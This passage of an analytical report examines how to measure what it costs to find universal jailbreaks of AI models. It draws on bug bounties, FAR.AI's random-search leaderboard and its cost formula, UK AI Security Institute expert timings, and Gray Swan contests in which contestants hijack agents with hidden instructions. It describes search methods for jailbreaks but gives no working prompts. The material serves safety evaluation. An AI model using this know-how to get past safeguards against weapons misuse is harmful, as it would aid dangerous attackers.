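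The events of early 2025 support this argument. No single technique succeeded on all ten questions in Sharma and colleagues' automated test of their improved classifiers, and they took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. A participant in the February challenge then found a universal jailbreak for a guarded version of the same model. The classifiers may have differed in detail, but the automated test clearly missed something that people could find.

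Bounty participants also get help that most criminals lack. In 2024, Anthropic described the system's design to them and gave them feedback on their answers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a conservative test, because a typical attacker could not judge the answers so accurately. If people fail with this much help, an amateur working alone will probably fail too. The argument is weaker for a state weapons programme, whose scientists can judge the answers themselves.

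Sharma and colleagues add that a safeguard can be useful even if attackers partly succeed. In a deliberately simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6%. An attacker who can retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere will do much better.

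An unclaimed bounty is fairly good evidence that amateurs will struggle to find a jailbreak, but much weaker evidence about well-funded experts. Bounties can also reveal weaknesses that automated tests miss. Developers could make unclaimed bounties stronger evidence with little effort by publishing more about each search.

### What a programme should report

Loke and colleagues recommend that readers of reports on a drug's side effects check how the investigators defined and looked for them, and whether they left any patients out. Researchers who ask patients about specific symptoms find many more side effects than those who wait for complaints, so a report of no side effects means little without these details. The same is true of a report that no jailbreaks were found. The table applies these checks to Anthropic's two best-documented null results.

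| What to report | Why it matters | 2024 prototype | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome, won or not | Developers could otherwise announce only null results | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | One high-risk find, no universal jailbreak |
| The test for success | A harder test makes a null result more likely | Ten questions, at half the detail | Eight questions, at half the detail |
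| Total effort | The rule of three needs hours, and automated searches need queries as well | 4,720 hours, with an interval | 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries |
| Hours for each person | Many short searches may miss an attack that needs a long one | Total hours and 183 active participants | Total hours only |
| Who could take part | The result covers only people like the participants | 405 invited from 800 applicants | Not given |
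| Rewards offered and paid | Pay affects who searches and for how long | Up to $15,000, with $95,000 paid | Up to $35,000, with no total |
| Harmless traffic refused | A system that refuses too much is easier to defend | About 44% of all traffic refused | 0.05% of all traffic refused |

Developers should also report any successes they exclude. Sharma and colleagues were right not to blame the classifiers for the apparent universal jailbreak of 2024, which came from a deployment error. But an attacker would not have cared which part of the system failed, and Cunningham and colleagues later described reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. If that jailbreak counts as a break of the whole system, the 4,720 hours contain one find instead of none, and the lower bound on the average time per find falls from about 1,570 hours to about 1,000.

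The bounty report should also include successful jailbreaks from outside the bounty, with the hours and computing they took. The footnote about the two-stage version changes the meaning of the null result more than a few thousand more participant hours would have.

None of this requires a developer to reveal how any jailbreak worked. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their total hours and the number of successful claims without disclosing its questions or breaking its non-disclosure agreements. Promising these figures before the bounty opens would be better still, because the developer wouldn't yet know whether they would be flattering.

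## Measuring the cost to break without a bounty

Outsiders who lack a developer's bounty records can estimate how hard its model is to break by attacking the version that customers use and adding up what the attacks cost. In July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tried this on models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the results in dollars per universal jailbreak.

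FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public methods. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers tested 1,000 chosen at random. An experienced tester also put together 500 by hand.

The researchers tried these candidates on requests about five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a candidate universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject. Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk vulnerability is the same proportion, six questions out of eight. Anthropic's top reward required answers to every question, so some of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks might not have qualified for it.

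### From attempts to dollars

The simplest estimate divides the money spent on attacking a model by the number of jailbreaks found. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also give a formula for an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. In slightly simplified notation, it is

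expected cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *D*.

The price of one attempt, *c*, is what the developer charges to process one request and its answer. The part in square brackets is the average number of requests spent on each candidate. The attacker first tries a candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least four. A share *s* of candidates pass this screen, and each of those gets another 95 requests. Timm and colleagues chose the total of 103 as enough to tell a candidate that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time.

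The pool contains *V* candidates, and roughly *W* of them would pass both the screen and the full test, so the attacker tries an average of *V* / *W* candidates before finding one that works. *D* corrects for near-duplicates and equals 1 when all the working candidates are different.

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 candidates work. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 requests, or about 88 cents, on each candidate and tries about 50 candidates, for a total of $44. If *D* is 1.5, the estimate rises to $66. Without the screen, each candidate would cost $5.15 and the total would be $258 before multiplying by *D*.

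To calculate *D*, Timm and colleagues compare the building blocks in each pair of candidates. If two candidates use six different blocks in total and share two of them, their similarity is one third. Ten equally good candidates that all resemble each other this much count as 2.5 distinct ones, so *D* is 4 and the estimated cost quadruples.

This correction for similarity is hard to justify for an attacker who searches at random. If 20 of 1,000 candidates work, a random search takes about 50 tries whether the 20 are near-copies or completely different. The correction is better suited to measuring the effort of finding another jailbreak after the developer blocks the first, because the same repair may block all the near-copies.

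### What FAR.AI found

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by random search or with the expert's candidates.

The formula gives higher figures than these averages, partly because it estimates the cost for each subject separately.

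| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

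The estimated cost to break a model depends on what its developer charges as well as on its safeguards. Gemini's average cost to break is 4.8 times Grok's, but a random candidate was only 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini. The rest of the gap comes from the cost of the search, which was about $5,000 for Gemini and $3,700 for Grok. If Google halved its prices, Gemini's estimated cost to break would also halve, with no change in its safeguards.

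Skill considerably reduces the number of attempts needed. Of the 500 candidates the expert put together, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 were for Gemini, so someone using this collection would expect to succeed within two or three tries on either model. The dollar estimates cover only random search and don't include the expert's time.

In biology, random search found no jailbreaks for any of the four models. The expert's candidates produced ten biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. The estimates therefore give no ranking of the four models in biology, the subject that Anthropic's and OpenAI's main jailbreak bounties cover.

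Grading errors may be part of the reason. FAR.AI used an AI model to grade the answers, then had people check a sample of 600. The model had missed 20 of the 60 successful biology answers, compared with 5 of 44 in cyber. If it misses a third of successes at random, a jailbreak that succeeded on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be entirely random, since ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than it first appears.

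Timm and colleagues think grading errors don't affect comparisons between models, and the grader did miss similar shares of successful answers from Gemini and Grok 4.3. But the sample contained no successful answers from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so nobody could check how often the grader missed successes from these models.

Grading causes even larger problems for success rates, the most common measure in jailbreak research. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight methods on three small models. One method's success rate was 96% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing.

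Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of 90 independent attempts will succeed. In one comparison, Nguyen and colleagues changed how many answers each of two methods could produce, and the method that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for different numbers of attempts. For a budget of ten attempts, the model passes only if it resists all ten. Counting attempts comes closer to measuring cost, since more attempts take more money or time. However, OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product.

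### Testing the $14,200 minimum

Timm and colleagues report a cost of "more than $14,200" wherever random search found no universal jailbreak. They are 95% confident that, if one exists, an attacker would have to spend at least that much on average to find it. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be equally confident that an attacker must try at least 333 on average, though a lucky one could succeed on the first try.

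The $14,200 figure looks too high for the attacker that the formula describes. It works out to about $43 for each of the 333 candidates, or 41 cents for each of the 103 requests in a full test. An attacker who uses the first eight requests as a screen spends only about $3.30 on each candidate that fails. If nearly all the candidates fail, as they presumably did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the minimum total is about $1,100.

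Other results suggest that $14,200 is not a separate estimate for each model. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for all four models, although the models' prices differ. They also give it for an attacker who skips the screen, although skipping it should cost up to 13 times as much. When they vary the screen's size and strictness, the minimum stays between $12,500 and $14,200. By the formula, that would happen only if most candidates passed the screen.

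Using $1,100 instead would not change the ranking, because it is still about twice Gemini's highest cost and five times Grok's. But it would weaken FAR.AI's claim that the cost to break varies more than a hundredfold between models. In chemistry, for example, the minimum for Fable 5 would be about 11 times the cost for Grok, compared with 139 times at $14,200.

Both minimums apply only to someone who searches FAR.AI's pool at random with FAR.AI's software. The estimate excludes the cost of building the software and the attacker's time. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that, for attackers without these tools, the results are useful for comparing models but are not an absolute price. A real attacker might also lose access partway through the search, since hundreds of failed jailbreaks would be conspicuous. According to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI may restrict or suspend accounts that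 repeatedly set off its monitors.

A random search that found nothing is no evidence about the cost of a better search method, which could be much less than the minimum. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them on so many candidates would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

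OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 confirms that the institute's experts often found universal cyber jailbreaks for the model within hours. FAR.AI's minimum for the same subject, $14,200, would pay for 71 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour, so these jailbreaks probably cost much less.

However, OpenAI had given the institute the exact wording of its policies, the safety monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. OpenAI also blocked the specific jailbreaks before the release, and FAR.AI tested the model afterwards. The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore be expensive to break by random search but fairly cheap for experts with inside information to break.

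OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost over $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved its safeguards. But OpenAI was looking for as many weaknesses as possible, so its total spending is a poor estimate of what a single jailbreak costs.

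### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other, roughly 40 times as long. This measure includes the labour that FAR.AI leaves out.

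These times avoid two problems with bounty results. The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, so their times are not censored. They are also salaried, so they have less reason than bounty participants to give up early. The institute's standard is also demanding, because the jailbroken model must be almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards.

The comparison still overstates how much harder discovery became. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. The seven-hour jailbreak was new. Ten minutes is therefore closer to the time needed to copy an attack, while seven hours is closer to the time needed to discover one. An attacker who only wants the answers may not care about this distinction, because the older system was still faster to break.

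Two measured times are also very little data. Under the constant-rate model, the true ratio between the systems' average times could be anything from about 2 to 800. The institute's testers had probably become more skilled between the tests, which would hide some of the improvement in safeguards.

Later results don't continue the rise. The institute's experts needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for the newest version of ChatGPT at the time. The GPT-5.5 test covered hacking, whereas the seven-hour test covered biology, which developers usually defend more heavily, so six hours for hacking could still be an improvement. The institute's posts up to late October 2026 do not include a newer time for biology.

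The count of experts' hours also leaves out computing. The Star describes them using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another, unnamed system. If such a program runs for eight hours overnight, the tester may count only one hour of work. The prompts probably cost little compared with an expert's pay, but the time spent building the program may be a significant cost, which the institute can spread over many tests.

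Experts with special access need fewer hours than an outsider would. OpenAI says it has given the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so that the experts could attack the others separately. If such access makes experts ten times as fast, the same people would need 70 hours as ordinary customers, rather than the seven hours they took.

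The institute's main finding is that the effort needed to break a model varies with what its developers chose to protect. Some recent systems resist the institute's experts for many hours, while basic, widely available jailbreaks work on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

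### Prize contests

Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people to attack AI models. Its largest, which opened in October 2026, has $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that contestants try to hijack AI agents, which browse the web or use other software on someone's behalf, by hiding instructions in material the agents will read. This is a different task from finding a universal jailbreak, so the prizes can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or OpenAI's rewards.

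A prize pool also doesn't set a price per attack, because the sponsors fix the total before anyone knows how many attacks will succeed. With a $300,000 pool, the average payment is $3,000 if contestants find 100 successful attacks and $30 if they find 10,000.

The prize pool has more influence on how much searching people do. Contestants who care only about money should together put in at most about $300,000 worth of time, or 4,000 hours at $75 an hour. If the models become twice as hard to break, the same 4,000 hours will produce half as many successful attacks. The number of successful attacks per hour would measure difficulty, and outsiders could calculate it if Gray Swan published the number of successful attacks and the hours spent.

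Contests can still give a rough ranking. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's 2024 contest people broke some open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. These are elapsed times, so they depend on how many people are trying.

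The people taking part have changed as well. Fredrikson says that attacking agents requires more technical expertise than tricking a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. A drop in successful attacks in 2026 could mean that the models are stronger or that people like that lawyer have stopped entering.

### The measures side by side

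The table converts hours of labour to dollars at $100 to $200 an hour, which puts most of these results on one scale. That rate is reasonable for specialists but high for many bounty participants. The bounty hours come from Cunningham and colleagues. The figure for all participants is the report's earlier estimate, based on the number of queries they sent.

| Measure | Result | Cost in dollars | Main omission |
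|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, random search on Grok 4.5 | 63 universal jailbreaks | $58 each, for computing | Labour and software |
| FAR.AI, random search on GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 per subject, or about $1,100 with the screen | Labour, software and adaptive attacks |
| UK AI Security Institute, older system, biology | 10 minutes | $17 to $33 | The time someone else spent finding the weakness |
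| UK AI Security Institute, newer system, biology | Over 7 hours | At least $700 to $1,400 | Computing and the value of special access |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | $600 to $1,200 | Computing and the value of special access |
| Bounty winners, Anthropic's oldest safeguard | 27 hours on average | $2,700 to $5,400 | Everyone who failed |
| Bounty winner, Anthropic's single classifier | 100 hours | $10,000 to $20,000 | Everyone who failed |
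| All bounty participants, oldest safeguard | About 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak | $150,000 to $300,000 | Differences in skill |

Developers' top rewards have mostly been between $25,000 and $50,000, which is about 5 to 19 times the value of the 27 hours that winners worked on average, and 1.25 to 5 times the value of the 100 hours. Someone who looked only at the winners would conclude that developers were overpaying, or that jailbreaks were much cheaper to find than the rewards implied.

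Counting every participant's hours leads to the opposite conclusion. At 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak, even a $50,000 reward pays $33 an hour, and the $25,000 that Anthropic offered for breaking Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classifiers pays about $17. A reward can therefore be several times the value of the winner's time and still be much less than that of the whole group's.

The institute's results are the hardest to reconcile with the rewards. If its experts could break a bounty's target in seven hours, a $25,000 reward would pay them about $3,600 an hour and a $50,000 reward about $7,100, which would give people with those skills an excellent reason to enter. Even if they needed ten times as long without special access, they would earn about $360 to $710 an hour.

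Several explanations are possible. The bounties may use stronger safeguards than the ones the institute's experts attacked, or a stricter test of success. Special access may help by much more than a factor of ten. Government testers may be unable to accept a company's money, and other people with the same skills may be too few, or too well paid elsewhere, to affect the results. All of these explanations are consistent with Anthropic's participants finding only one universal jailbreak of the single classifier, after 100 hours.

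Comparisons between models tested by the same method are more reliable than the dollar figures. FAR.AI tried the same candidate attacks on every model, so its finding that Grok and Gemini were easier to break than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol does not depend on what an hour of labour is worth. But the finding is limited to the kind of attacker that FAR.AI simulated. The results also can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, because no attack succeeded against either.

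The institute could resolve much of the uncertainty about expert hours by timing two similar teams on the same model, one with the institute's usual access and one with only a customer's access. If the team with customer access took 70 hours, its labour would cost $7,000 to $14,000, and a $25,000 reward should attract similar experts. If it took 500 hours, its labour would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and even OpenAI's increased reward would at best barely cover that.
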